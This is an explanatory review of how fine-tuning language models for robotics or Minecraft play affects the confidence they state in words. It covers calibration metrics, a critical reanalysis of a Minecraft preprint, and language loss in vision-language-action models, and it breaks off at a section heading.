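# How fine-tuning language models to act affects the confidence they state in words

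## What it means for an acting agent to state its confidence

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text (a token) from the text so far. Since about 2023, researchers have been building these models into embodied agents, which are systems that perceive and act in a physical or simulated world, such as a robot arm that clears a table or a character in the video game Minecraft. To make a general model better at this work, developers often fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples or tasks.

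Many of these agents can also output a number for how likely they are to succeed. Whoever supervises the agent could use that number to decide whether to let it carry on, make it look again, or take over. The number helps only if it is roughly right, and there is some reason to suspect that training a model to act makes the number less accurate. That suspicion is hard to test as stated because "agent", "fine-tuning" and "confidence" can each mean several things.

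### Planners and controllers

In one common design, a language model plans by writing subgoals in text, such as "pick up the red mug", and a separate software controller turns each subgoal into movement. The model bases its subgoals on an instruction and a picture or description of the scene. Most robot planners are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text.

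In the other design, the model outputs the actions itself. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) defines a vision-language-action model (VLA) as a VLM fine-tuned to output robot actions alongside text or instead of it. RT-2, the 2023 system that gave the class its name, outputs actions as tokens, the same way it outputs words. Each dimension of a movement (how far to turn the wrist, whether to close the gripper) has a fixed set of possible values, each value has its own token, and the model picks one token per dimension. Instead of tokens, many newer robot models use flow matching, which starts from random noise and refines it into a stretch of smooth motion. Kadam and Parsa call this the current default in frontier systems.

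Many systems combine a planner with a VLA. In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) used a Gemini model as the planner and a VLA as the controller. In one test, the planner had to forecast how long the controller would need for each subgoal, and it regained control when that time ran out. This worked worst of the three hand-over rules they tried. They think this is probably because the controller's behavior is too random to time in advance. The planner was forecasting duration rather than success, but a planner that has to state its chance of success faces the same problem, because the answer depends on other software. A VLA avoids this problem because it produces its own movements, but its job doesn't require it to answer questions in words, which makes it difficult to get a stated confidence from it.

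### What fine-tuning rewards

Instruction tuning trains a model on pairs of a question (or instruction) and a written answer, making that answer more probable. For a planner, the answer can be a smaller instruction. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) describes a small Gemma 3 model that learned to predict low-level robot instructions from a high-level one. The output is still ordinary language, though of a narrow kind.

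Imitation, or behavioural cloning, uses recordings instead. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) describes it as matching the behaviour of expert demonstrators, and *RL$^2$-VLA* (2026) gives the usual objective:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_t,\ell_t)\right]$$

Here $o_t$ is what the robot observed at time $t$, $\ell_t$ is the instruction, $a_{t:t+H}$ is the recorded sequence of actions, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to those actions. The model scores best when its probabilities match how often demonstrators took each action. If half of them went left around a chair and half went right, a perfectly trained model gives each route a probability of 0.5, even if both routes always work. So a low probability on an action can mean that there were several good options rather than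 that the robot is likely to fail.

Reinforcement learning on success has no recording to copy. The agent acts, receives a reward $r_t$ (in the simplest case 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails), and training raises the expected total

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}r_t\right]$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount that can make later rewards count for less. If one action works slightly more often than another, this objective favours putting all the probability on it. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, make a similar point about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training chatbots: it concentrates probability on the preferred answers and doesn't try to match how frequent the possible answers are.

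Developers often train the same model with more than one of these objectives. According to Kadam and Parsa, supervised fine-tuning on the target robot is the default, and reinforcement learning from a deployed robot's own attempts has only recently become practical at scale. None of the three objectives, in its plain form, includes a term for whether the model's stated confidence is right, so unless someone adds one, any change in that confidence is a side effect of the training.

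### Confidence in words and confidence in tokens

Verbalised confidence is a probability or degree of certainty that the model writes as text, such as "I am 90% confident". Token probability is the probability the model assigns to a token as it generates it, and it does not appear in the text. The two are easy to confuse because a written number also consists of tokens. For example, a model that assigns a probability of 0.99 to the token "50" when stating its confidence will almost certainly write that it is 50% confident.

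For a VLA that uses action tokens, Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, take the probability of the selected token in each of the $D$ dimensions of the movement and average them:

$$c_t = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\max_k\, p_{t,k}^{(d)}$$

where $p_{t,k}^{(d)}$ is the probability of token $k$ for dimension $d$ at time $t$. This action-token probability needs no words at all, and they tested it as a forecast of whether the robot would succeed. It does need tokens, so the formula doesn't carry over directly to models that use flow matching.

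Studies disagree about whether a model's stated confidence or its answer probability is the better signal. Tian and colleagues found that several chatbots' stated numbers were usually better calibrated than their answer probabilities, which were estimated by sampling each answer repeatedly. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites other work that found token probabilities better on less common questions, and shows that the better signal can depend on how one measures, even for identical answers. The stated number also reflects more than the token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that a model's internal activations just after its answer explained 38% of the variance in stated confidence beyond what the answer's token probabilities explained. These findings all come from question answering, where there is one answer to be confident about, while an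 agent's stated confidence could refer to more than one thing.

### Confident of what?

When an agent states a confidence of 0.9, it might be referring to a perception (that shape is a pig), the next step (this grasp will hold), or the whole episode, meaning one attempt at a task from the first observation to success, failure or the time limit. In *Uncertainty in Action*, for example, Yu, Shah and colleagues (2025) asked Minecraft agents for their confidence in perception and action separately, and averaged the step scores into one score for the task.

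For deciding whether to intervene, the episode is usually what matters. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, writes the target as

$$c_t \approx P(Y=1\mid h_t)$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the episode eventually succeeds and $h_t$ is everything that has happened up to step $t$. He also doubts that "is this step correct?" has a definite answer in long tasks. Several routes may lead to the goal, so several different actions may be right at the same moment.

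Even when each step has a clear right and wrong, an agent's stated confidence can be accurate for every step without its average being accurate for the whole episode. Suppose a task has twenty steps, each step succeeds independently with probability 0.95, and any failed step makes the whole task fail. An agent that states 0.95 at every step is accurate about each one, but the episode succeeds with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36, far below the agent's average stated confidence of 0.95.

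Multiplying the step numbers looks like the obvious repair. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show with a coin that it fails too. Let a task have two steps, and let both succeed if the coin lands heads. Each step succeeds half the time, so a stated 0.5 is correct for each, and the product is 0.25. But the steps succeed or fail together, and the true chance of success is 0.5. Now let step one succeed on heads and step two on tails. The step numbers are still correct, the product is still 0.25, and the agent never succeeds. For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the chance that both succeed is

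$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

and nothing in the separate step numbers reveals $\rho$. Lin and colleagues measured this dependence in ALFWorld, a simulated household that agents navigate through text. In both models they tested, success on a step went together with success on the steps before it, and beyond the first few steps the product of the step success rates came out too low. That is a useful clue for diagnosis. Positive dependence of this kind makes a multiplied estimate too pessimistic, so if an agent's multiplied estimate is far too optimistic, the fault probably lies in the step numbers themselves. (The multiplication also assumes that no failure can be repaired. An agent that notices a failed grasp and tries again breaks the assumption.)

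Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) point out in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* that an early mistake, such as choosing the wrong tool, can spoil the rest of the task and leave the agent highly confident in a wrong result. Each later step may be sensible given the mistake. Zollo and Zemel describe the same problem in robot movement, where a policy may still give high probability to its next action after the task has become impossible.

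### How to score the number

Once it is clear which event the number refers to, one can compare it with what happened. Let $c_i$ be the stated confidence on attempt $i$, and let $Y_i$ be 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. Calibration is agreement between the two over many attempts:

$$\Pr(Y=1\mid c=p)=p \quad\text{for every value } p \text{ that the agent states}$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. Sort $n$ attempts into groups $B_1,\dots,B_M$ of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

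$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{success rate}(B_m)-\text{average confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) ignores the size of the numbers and looks only at their order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success $i$ got higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure $j$, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr(c_i>c_j)+\tfrac12\Pr(c_i=c_j)$$

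A value of 1 means that every success ranks above every failure, and 0.5 is what guessing gives. The Brier score, finally, is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-Y_i)^2$$

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks. It states a confidence of 0.9 on five and succeeds at three of them. It states 0.6 on the other five and succeeds at one.

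- **ECE.** At 0.9 the success rate is 0.6, a gap of 0.3. At 0.6 the success rate is 0.2, a gap of 0.4. Each group holds half the tasks, so the ECE is $0.5\times0.3+0.5\times0.4=0.35$.
- **AUROC.** There are four successes and six failures, which makes 24 pairs. In 12 of them the success has the higher number, in 10 the numbers are equal, and in 2 the failure has the higher number. That gives $(12+5)/24$, about 0.71.
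- **Brier score.** The 0.9 group contributes $3\times0.01+2\times0.81=1.65$ and the 0.6 group $1\times0.16+4\times0.36=1.60$. The total of 3.25 over ten tasks gives 0.325.

An agent with the same results could state 0.4, its average success rate, every time. All its tasks would then fall into one group, where confidence and success rate are both 0.4, so its ECE would be zero. Every pair would be a tie, so its AUROC would be 0.5. Its confidence would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which tasks will fail. Similarly, Tian and colleagues describe a system that guesses yes-or-no answers at random and states 50% each time, which gives it a perfect ECE. Evaluating stated confidence therefore requires both ECE and AUROC.

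A third agent behaves like the first but has a corrected confidence scale. It states 0.6 where the first stated 0.9, and 0.2 where the first stated 0.6.

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on five tasks, 0.6 on five | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.325 |
| 0.4 on all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 |
| 0.6 on five tasks, 0.2 on five | 0 | 0.71 | 0.200 |

The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to separate good attempts from bad ones, so the corrected agent scores best. But it combines the two in one number. The agent that always states 0.4 scores better than the first agent, even though a constant confidence gives no information about individual tasks, because the first agent's overconfidence hurts its score more than its ability to rank attempts helps.

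In small samples, a single result can also change these scores considerably. One more success in the 0.6 group would cut the first agent's ECE from 0.35 to 0.25. Lin and colleagues add that the number and placement of the groups affect ECE, sometimes enough to change which method looks better. Hathidara notes that an agent can get a high AUROC by recognising which tasks are hard, even if it can't tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

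### What a bad number could mean

The first agent in the table has a high ECE, but its stated confidence still ranks its attempts fairly well, and rescaling corrects the numbers. An AUROC near 0.5 is harder to interpret. The model may have no information about which attempts will fail, or its internal activations may hold that information without it reaching the text. Research on general language models gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review by Steyvers and Peters that found a persistent gap between the confidence recoverable from token probabilities and the less reliable confidence that models state in words.

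A model may also fail to state a readable confidence at all. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) separates this problem from whether the stated confidence is calibrated, and Hathidara's experiments show how the two can be confused. He counted a missing or malformed confidence tag as 0.5, and on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, his untrained model wrote the tag correctly in only 8% of samples. Its AUROC was 0.502, but with so few readable numbers, that score is weak evidence about whether the model could distinguish its successes from its failures.

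An agent's calibration error may come from something other than the fine-tuning. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* found average stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy in an audit of language models answering questions, so a model can be badly overconfident without any training to act. A lower success rate can also raise the error by itself. An agent that always states 0.9 has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.1 if it succeeds 80% of the time and 0.5 if it succeeds 40% of the time.

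Yu and colleagues' two fine-tuned Minecraft models stated confidence less accurately than a general model did, and they suggested that this was because the models' language abilities had degenerated. This is one of several possible explanations. A fine-tuned agent that states its confidence inaccurately may have lost the knowledge of its limits, or the ability to put that knowledge into words, or it may have lost neither.

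## The Minecraft comparison of general and fine-tuned agents

The suggestion that fine-tuning harms an agent's stated confidence comes from a preprint that Yu and colleagues posted in March 2025 and labelled as work in progress. They ran a Minecraft character with three models, prompted each model to state its confidence as it played, and compared the answers with the results. GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, is a general model. The other two, MineLLM and STEVE, are open models that other researchers had fine-tuned on Minecraft material.

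### Thirty tasks and an averaged score

The test had thirty tasks, ten at each of three levels of difficulty. Easy tasks include finding a pig and mining a log. Medium tasks include finding a cow in the desert and smelting an iron ingot. Hard tasks add more conditions (find a pig near grass, in a forest, in the daytime) or more steps. The hardest is obtaining a diamond, which requires the agent to make a series of better and better pickaxes. Each model had five episodes per task, with a limit of 6,000 game steps.

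Yu and colleagues checked the agent's confidence in what it saw against the simulator's record of the scene, and its confidence in its plans against task success. They averaged the step scores "across five independent task episodes", which could mean either that each episode got its own score or that each task got one score for all five. The results for each model could therefore be based on 150 data points or on 30.

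Averaging can also hide a late drop in confidence. Suppose an agent states a confidence of 0.9 for ninety steps, then falls into a ravine and states 0.2 for the last ten. Its average is 0.83, which a confident and successful run could also produce, so this scoring gives the agent little credit for recognizing its failure.

### How MineLLM and STEVE learned Minecraft

Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) introduced MineLLM in *MP5* as one part of a larger Minecraft system. They started from Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot with 13 billion parameters, and connected it to an image encoder that other researchers had trained on Minecraft. For training data, they took about 50,000 pictures in the simulator, recorded what was in view, and had ChatGPT write instructions to go with them. This produced 500,000 examples, each pairing an instruction about a picture with the right response. They trained with LoRA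 (low-rank adaptation), which adds small trainable matrices to a model and leaves its original weights fixed.

MineLLM was trained to answer questions about Minecraft images, not to plan. In the MP5 system, GPT-4 broke the task into subgoals, chose the actions and checked whether they had worked. Yu and colleagues describe each of their three models as the agent's "backbone", but they don't say whether GPT-4 still did this work when they tested MineLLM. If it did, MineLLM may have been stating its confidence in GPT-4's plan; otherwise, MineLLM was doing work it hadn't been trained for.

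STEVE did learn to plan. Zhao, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *See and Think*, built it from Llama 2, Meta's open language model, in versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They also used LoRA, and they trained in two stages:

- **Questions and answers.** The model learned from about 20,000 question-and-answer pairs, which GPT-3.5 had extracted from the Minecraft wiki and Reddit.
- **Imitation of GPT-4.** The model then played in the simulator. GPT-4 received the same inputs, and training treated GPT-4's output as the correct answer.

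STEVE writes its plans as text, and a search over 210 ready-made scripts finds the code that carries out each step. Yu and colleagues don't say which size of STEVE they used.

Both models were therefore trained to produce written language. VLAs, by contrast, learn to output motor commands, and other researchers have measured severe language loss in them. Training on narrow text data can also damage a model's language, but not necessarily to the same degree. Neither paper describes a training example that includes a stated confidence.

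Neither paper tests general language ability, but Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4, Claude 2 and human raters score answers to 1,000 held-out Minecraft questions from 0 to 10. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters averaged 6.89 before fine-tuning and 8.12 after, slightly above GPT-4's 8.04. STEVE's written answers therefore improved on the subject it was trained on, but the scores are little evidence of whether it got worse at other things, such as describing its own uncertainty. MineLLM has no comparable before-and-after test, because Qin and colleagues measured how well the whole system played.

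### Five ways of asking

Yu and colleagues asked for confidence with five different prompts. Each came in two versions, one about perception and one about action.

- **Plain** (they call it "vanilla"). The agent reads the task, gives its answer and explains how confident it is.
- **Self-intervention.** The agent answers in one session. In a separate session, it gets the task and its own answer back and states its confidence in that answer.
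- **Chain-of-thought.** The agent works through the scene or the task step by step before it answers and states its confidence.
- **Plan and solve.** The agent first writes a plan, then states its confidence in each action and in the outcome.
- **Top-K.** The agent gives its K best descriptions or plans, each with a probability of being right.

They link chain-of-thought to induction, plan-and-solve to deduction, and Top-K to abduction (inferring the most plausible explanation). These pairings are loose, since step-by-step reasoning isn't limited to inductive problems. The results don't depend on them.

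| Prompt | ECE: GPT-4V | ECE: MineLLM | ECE: STEVE | AUROC: GPT-4V | AUROC: MineLLM | AUROC: STEVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Self-intervention | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Plan and solve | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Top-K | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

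GPT-4V has the lowest calibration error and the highest AUROC in every row. With the plain prompt, MineLLM's confidence is close to useless for telling successes from failures.

Yu and colleagues conclude from this that fine-tuned models "struggle to generalize confidence estimation effectively". They suggest that "one likely reason" is that MineLLM and STEVE have "degenerated language capabilities", which limit how reliably they can put uncertainty into words. They did not test this explanation or measure the language ability of any of the three models.

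### Making the agent look again

The prompts change how the agent reports its confidence. Yu and colleagues also tried three techniques, which they call execution policies, that give the agent more to base its report on. With action sampling, the agent generates several possible actions and considers how each might turn out. With scenario reinterpretation, it looks at the same scene again with a different focus, such as the trees or whatever is to its right. With hypothetical reasoning, it considers, for example, what it would do if the object in front of it were not an obstacle.

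They tested combinations of these with the plain prompt:

| Techniques added to the plain prompt | ECE: GPT-4V | ECE: MineLLM | ECE: STEVE | AUROC: GPT-4V | AUROC: MineLLM | AUROC: STEVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Sampling + reinterpretation | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Sampling + hypotheticals | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
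| Reinterpretation + hypotheticals | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| All three | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Using all three cuts MineLLM's calibration error by 0.17, more than GPT-4V's 0.10 or STEVE's 0.05. GPT-4V gains the most in AUROC.

Yu and colleagues also paired each technique with each prompt, and some of those results are more favourable to the fine-tuned models. MineLLM reaches an AUROC of 0.74 with chain-of-thought and scenario reinterpretation, above GPT-4V's 0.69 with the plain prompt. STEVE also reaches 0.74, with self-intervention and either action sampling or scenario reinterpretation. GPT-4V is still ahead when it gets the same help (0.82 in the pairing that suits MineLLM best), and picking the best of fifteen pairings would make any model look better. But MineLLM's weights are the same at 0.53 and at 0.74. If fine-tuning had destroyed its ability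 to state a useful confidence, no prompt should bring it back. The results are still consistent with a milder version of the language explanation, in which the model can express its uncertainty but needs more help to do so.

### How far to trust the numbers

The preprint has no error bars, but we can estimate how much these scores could vary by chance. If each of the 150 episodes counts as an independent observation and half succeed, a standard approximation gives the difference between two AUROCs a standard error of about 0.06. With the plain prompt, GPT-4V leads MineLLM by 0.16, roughly 2.5 standard errors, and STEVE by 0.11, which is fewer than two. If there was only one score per task, the standard error is about 0.14 and neither lead is clear. GPT-4V leads with all five prompts, but these comparisons use the same tasks and models, so they aren't independent.

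Another estimate comes from an experiment in which Yu and colleagues applied each of the three techniques between 0 and 15 times. At zero, no technique is in use, so the three ECEs should be the same, but they are 0.18, 0.25 and 0.23. If only chance separates those values, a difference of 0.07 between two other conditions could also be chance. The gaps between GPT-4V and the fine-tuned models with the plain prompt, 0.22 and 0.16, are more than twice that size.

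The preprint also contradicts itself in several places:

- **The plain prompt.** The main results give GPT-4V an ECE of 0.27 and an AUROC of 0.69. A separate chart for the plain prompt, with no added techniques and the same averaging over steps, has 0.18 and 0.76. Yu and colleagues don't name the model in that chart, but the values match none of the three models in the main results.
- **Top-K.** In the main results, Top-K lowers GPT-4V's ECE from 0.27 to 0.17. In a breakdown by difficulty, it raises ECE at every level, from 0.26 to 0.32 on easy tasks, 0.35 to 0.40 on medium ones and 0.33 to 0.41 on hard ones. The breakdown used a longer limit of 12,000 steps, which hardly seems enough to reverse the effect.
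- **Hypothetical reasoning.** Yu and colleagues write that it worsens STEVE's ECE with all five prompts. In their chart, it does so with three and slightly improves the other two. They also write that every technique improves GPT-4V's ECE with every prompt, but hypothetical reasoning raises it from 0.15 to 0.18 with plan and solve.
- **One technique or two.** Added to the plain prompt one at a time, the techniques leave MineLLM's ECE slightly worse, at 0.50 to 0.53 against 0.49. Any two together bring it down to between 0.32 and 0.37. They don't comment on this jump.
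- **Misquoted values.** For sampling with reinterpretation, they quote GPT-4V's scores as 0.17 and 0.83, which in their table belong to all three techniques together. They also quote a success rate of 22% on hard tasks with chain-of-thought, where the table has 18%.

None of these reverses the order of the three models, but they suggest that a difference of a few hundredths shouldn't be treated as meaningful. They also make the Top-K results for GPT-4V particularly doubtful.

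### What a lower success rate would do

If MineLLM and STEVE fail more often than GPT-4V, that alone could account for the whole gap in ECE, even if all three models express confidence in the same way. Two agents that always state a confidence of 0.85 would have ECEs of 0.25 and 0.45 if they succeeded 60% and 40% of the time, respectively. These are close to the plain-prompt values for GPT-4V (0.27) and for the fine-tuned models (0.49 and 0.43).

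It is hard to tell whether they did, because Yu and colleagues report success rates only for GPT-4V. With the plain prompt, it succeeded on 84% of easy tasks, 52% of medium ones and 17% of hard ones.

The original papers report mixed results. When Qin and colleagues used untuned Vicuna-13B as the planner in their MP5 system, it succeeded in 1.33% of attempts at the most basic tasks and in none at the harder ones, while GPT-4 succeeded in 96% of attempts at the basic ones. If MineLLM was planning for itself, its success rate may have been very low. On search tasks, however, MP5 did about as well when MineLLM answered the questions about images as when GPT-4V did (91% and 87.5% on the most complex searches). In Zhao and colleagues' own setup, STEVE made wooden, stone, iron and diamond tools in three out of three trials each, as did a version that ran on GPT-4.

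The preprint also gives indirect evidence of MineLLM's success rate. Yu and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve for identifying successes and for identifying failures. If confidence carries no information, the first score is roughly the share of attempts that succeeded, and the second is roughly the share that failed. An agent that succeeded 20% of the time would then score about 0.2 and 0.8. MineLLM with the plain prompt is close to this case, with an AUROC of 0.53, and its scores are 0.51 and 0.39. Taken at face value, these scores imply that MineLLM succeeded in about half of its attempts, much like GPT-4V, whose three success rates average 51%.

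If that's right, a low success rate can't explain MineLLM's calibration error. MineLLM would have to state near-total confidence almost every time to have an error of 0.49 while succeeding half the time. But the two scores add up to 0.90, and they should add up to about 1 when confidence is uninformative. Because the preprint has other inconsistencies, this is only weak evidence against the success-rate explanation and can't replace the missing rates.

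Another limit of a single ECE over all thirty tasks is that overconfidence and underconfidence can partly cancel out. GPT-4V made both errors. It succeeded 84% of the time on easy tasks, so overconfidence alone could have produced an ECE of at most 0.16. The reported ECE is 0.26, so it must have been underconfident on some of those tasks. On hard tasks it succeeded 17% of the time, so underconfidence alone could have produced an ECE of at most 0.17. The reported ECE is 0.33, so it must have been overconfident on some of them.

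### Why the AUROC gap is harder to explain away

Unlike ECE, AUROC isn't affected by the success rate in this way. An agent that always states 0.85 has an AUROC of 0.5 however often it succeeds. The AUROC gap is therefore better evidence than the ECE gap that the fine-tuned models' confidence was less informative.

It is less clear what the confidence was informative about. Tasks in this test vary enormously in difficulty, so Hathidara's caution about agents that merely recognise hard tasks applies here. Using GPT-4V's success rates, one can work out what an agent would score if it stated one number for every easy task, a lower one for every medium task and a lower one still for every hard task. With equal numbers of attempts at each level, a success outranks a failure when it comes from an easier level, and the two tie when they come from the same level:

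$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{0.84(0.48+0.83)+0.52(0.83)+\tfrac12\left[0.84(0.16)+0.52(0.48)+0.17(0.83)\right]}{(0.84+0.52+0.17)(0.16+0.48+0.83)}\approx 0.80$$

With the plain prompt, GPT-4V's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69, lower than the difficulty label alone would give. With chain-of-thought, the label alone would give 0.84, and GPT-4V scored 0.83. GPT-4V's plain-prompt AUROC was 0.76 on easy tasks, 0.54 on medium ones and 0.58 on hard ones. On the medium and hard tasks, it was barely better at ranking its attempts than MineLLM and STEVE were overall.

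By the same calculation, an agent that succeeded on only 30%, 10% and 2% of tasks at the three difficulty levels would still reach an AUROC of 0.76 if its stated confidence depended only on the level. A low success rate alone therefore doesn't explain MineLLM's 0.53. Either its successes had little to do with these difficulty levels, or its stated confidence wasn't reliably lower for harder tasks, such as obtaining a diamond, than for easier ones, such as finding a pig. A breakdown by level for MineLLM and STEVE would show which, but the preprint gives one only for GPT-4V.

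### The missing models

Even if MineLLM and STEVE do state a less informative confidence, fine-tuning may not be the reason. Yu and colleagues compared them with GPT-4V, which is a stronger model from another company, has its own training data and image encoder, and is presumably much larger. Any of these differences could affect how well it judges its own chances of success. To show that fine-tuning was responsible, they would have had to run Vicuna-13B and Llama 2 on the same thirty tasks, with the same prompts, before any Minecraft training.

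The untuned models probably do badly too. When Qin and colleagues tried open models as planners, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters also failed, with a success rate of 2% on the basic tasks. They attributed this to the open models' difficulty in handling long and varied text, a language weakness that these models had before anyone trained them on Minecraft. Hathidara's untuned shopping agent, with 7 billion parameters, rarely wrote its confidence in a readable form. Yu and colleagues don't report how often their models gave an unreadable answer, or how they scored one.

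The phrase "degenerated language capabilities" combines two claims. The first, that MineLLM and STEVE are worse with language than GPT-4V, is very likely true. The second, that they are worse than they were before fine-tuning, has been tested only once, when Zhao and colleagues compared Minecraft answers from before and after and found an improvement. Their test covered only the subject STEVE had been trained on, so it doesn't rule out a loss elsewhere. A direct test would be fairly easy, because removing the matrices that LoRA added to STEVE recovers the original language model.

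The published results are compatible with fine-tuning having harmed, improved or not changed the confidence ranking. Testing untuned Llama 2 in the same agent with the plain prompt would help distinguish these possibilities. If Llama 2 had an AUROC of 0.58, the same as STEVE, fine-tuning did not harm the ranking. If it scored lower, fine-tuning helped. If it scored 0.69, the same as GPT-4V, the whole gap between STEVE and GPT-4V appeared during fine-tuning, and the language explanation would be one of several candidates.

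### Two meanings of "generalize"

Yu and colleagues' claim that fine-tuned models "struggle to generalize" could mean that a prompt which improves GPT-4V's stated confidence doesn't do the same for a fine-tuned model. Or it could mean that a fine-tuned model's confidence is accurate on familiar tasks but inaccurate on new ones.

Their argument concerns the transfer of prompts. They point out that chain-of-thought brings GPT-4V's AUROC up to 0.83 but MineLLM's only to 0.64 and STEVE's to 0.72. These are final scores, though, and the fine-tuned models started lower. The change from the plain prompt is a better measure of whether the benefit carried over:

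| Prompt | ECE change: GPT-4V | MineLLM | STEVE | AUROC change: GPT-4V | MineLLM | STEVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-intervention | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.11 | +0.07 | +0.06 | +0.11 |
| Chain-of-thought | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.17 | +0.14 | +0.11 | +0.14 |
| Plan and solve | −0.12 | −0.10 | −0.17 | +0.13 | +0.08 | +0.09 |
| Top-K | −0.10 | −0.06 | −0.08 | +0.04 | +0.05 | +0.10 |

With chain-of-thought, STEVE's AUROC rises as much as GPT-4V's, and MineLLM's rises slightly less. ECE falls further for both fine-tuned models than for GPT-4V. The Top-K results support Yu and colleagues best, because Top-K reduces the fine-tuned models' ECE by less than GPT-4V's, although it raises their AUROC by more. But this support depends on GPT-4V's ECE of 0.17 with Top-K, which the paper's own breakdown by difficulty contradicts.

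One could object that a model with a larger error has more room to improve. In relative terms, chain-of-thought cuts ECE by 41% for GPT-4V, 40% for STEVE and 31% for MineLLM. So there is some sign that MineLLM benefits less, and none that STEVE does. This matters for the language explanation, because chain-of-thought asks the model to write more. A model that had lost much of its ability to reason in words should get less out of it, and STEVE doesn't. (The prompts may also work partly by making the agent play better. For GPT-4V, chain-of-thought raised the success rate on easy tasks from 84% to 94%.)

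Testing the other meaning, that confidence holds up on new tasks, would require comparing tasks that resemble a model's training data with tasks that don't. The thirty tasks would allow this for MineLLM. Its training pictures featured pigs and cows in many landscapes, so "find a pig" is familiar, but its image data did not teach it how to plan the crafting of a compass. If its confidence were accurate for the searches and poor for the crafting, it would have failed to generalise in the ordinary sense. Yu and colleagues don't make this comparison. They show how confidence changes across kinds of task only for GPT-4V, which had no Minecraft fine-tuning. Its ECE with chain-of-thought rises from 0.11 on easy tasks to 0.31 on hard ones.

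## How much language ability is lost when a model is trained to act

Yu, Shah and colleagues blamed degenerated language for the Minecraft models' inaccurate confidence, but they had not measured the degeneration. Other researchers have tested models' language before and after training them to act. Most of them worked on VLAs, and many found that almost no language ability was left. This is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities while it trains on new data.

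### Why learning to act damages language

Training changes a model's weights in small steps, each of which reduces the error on the current examples. The same weights also affect the model's other abilities. If all the examples are robot actions, one step changes the model's error on text by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{text}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{text}}\cdot g_{\text{act}}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $g_{\text{text}}$ and $g_{\text{act}}$ are the gradients of the two errors (the directions in weight space in which each error grows fastest). If the gradients point in similar directions, learning to act also improves the text. If they point in opposing directions, the text gets worse, and with no text among the examples, nothing corrects it.

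Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, argue that the loss of language ability starts with the difference between robot data and the text and images used in earlier training. Many VLAs represent movements with the tokens that the original model is least likely to produce. They found that, before any robot training, Gemma 3, an open model from Google, assigned far more probability to actions written in ordinary language than to the same kind of action written in rare tokens. A model that assigns almost no probability to the correct output has a large error, which causes a large update to its weights. The other common design adds a new module to produce actions. The module's weights start at random values, so its early errors can also disrupt the original model's weights.

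The weights change substantially when a model is trained to act. In *Bring Back Language to Actions*, Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) compared PaliGemma, a VLM with 3 billion parameters, with two VLAs that the company Physical Intelligence had built from it: π0-FAST, which outputs action tokens, and π0.5, which uses flow matching. They measured the cosine similarity between the weights, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. It was about 0.80 to 0.85 in the earliest layers and fell to about 0.65 to 0.70 in the deepest.

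Freezing the language layers during robot training might prevent this loss, but it can make the model much worse at acting. In *MAPS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) froze different parts of small VLAs during training. With all the language layers frozen, one model's success on four familiar tasks fell from 13.5% to zero, and another's success on 90 household tasks fell from 83% to 29%. Freezing the vision layers instead raised success to 20% and 92%, respectively. So the layers that the model needs for language are also the ones that most need to change, at least when the output is motor commands.

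### Before and after

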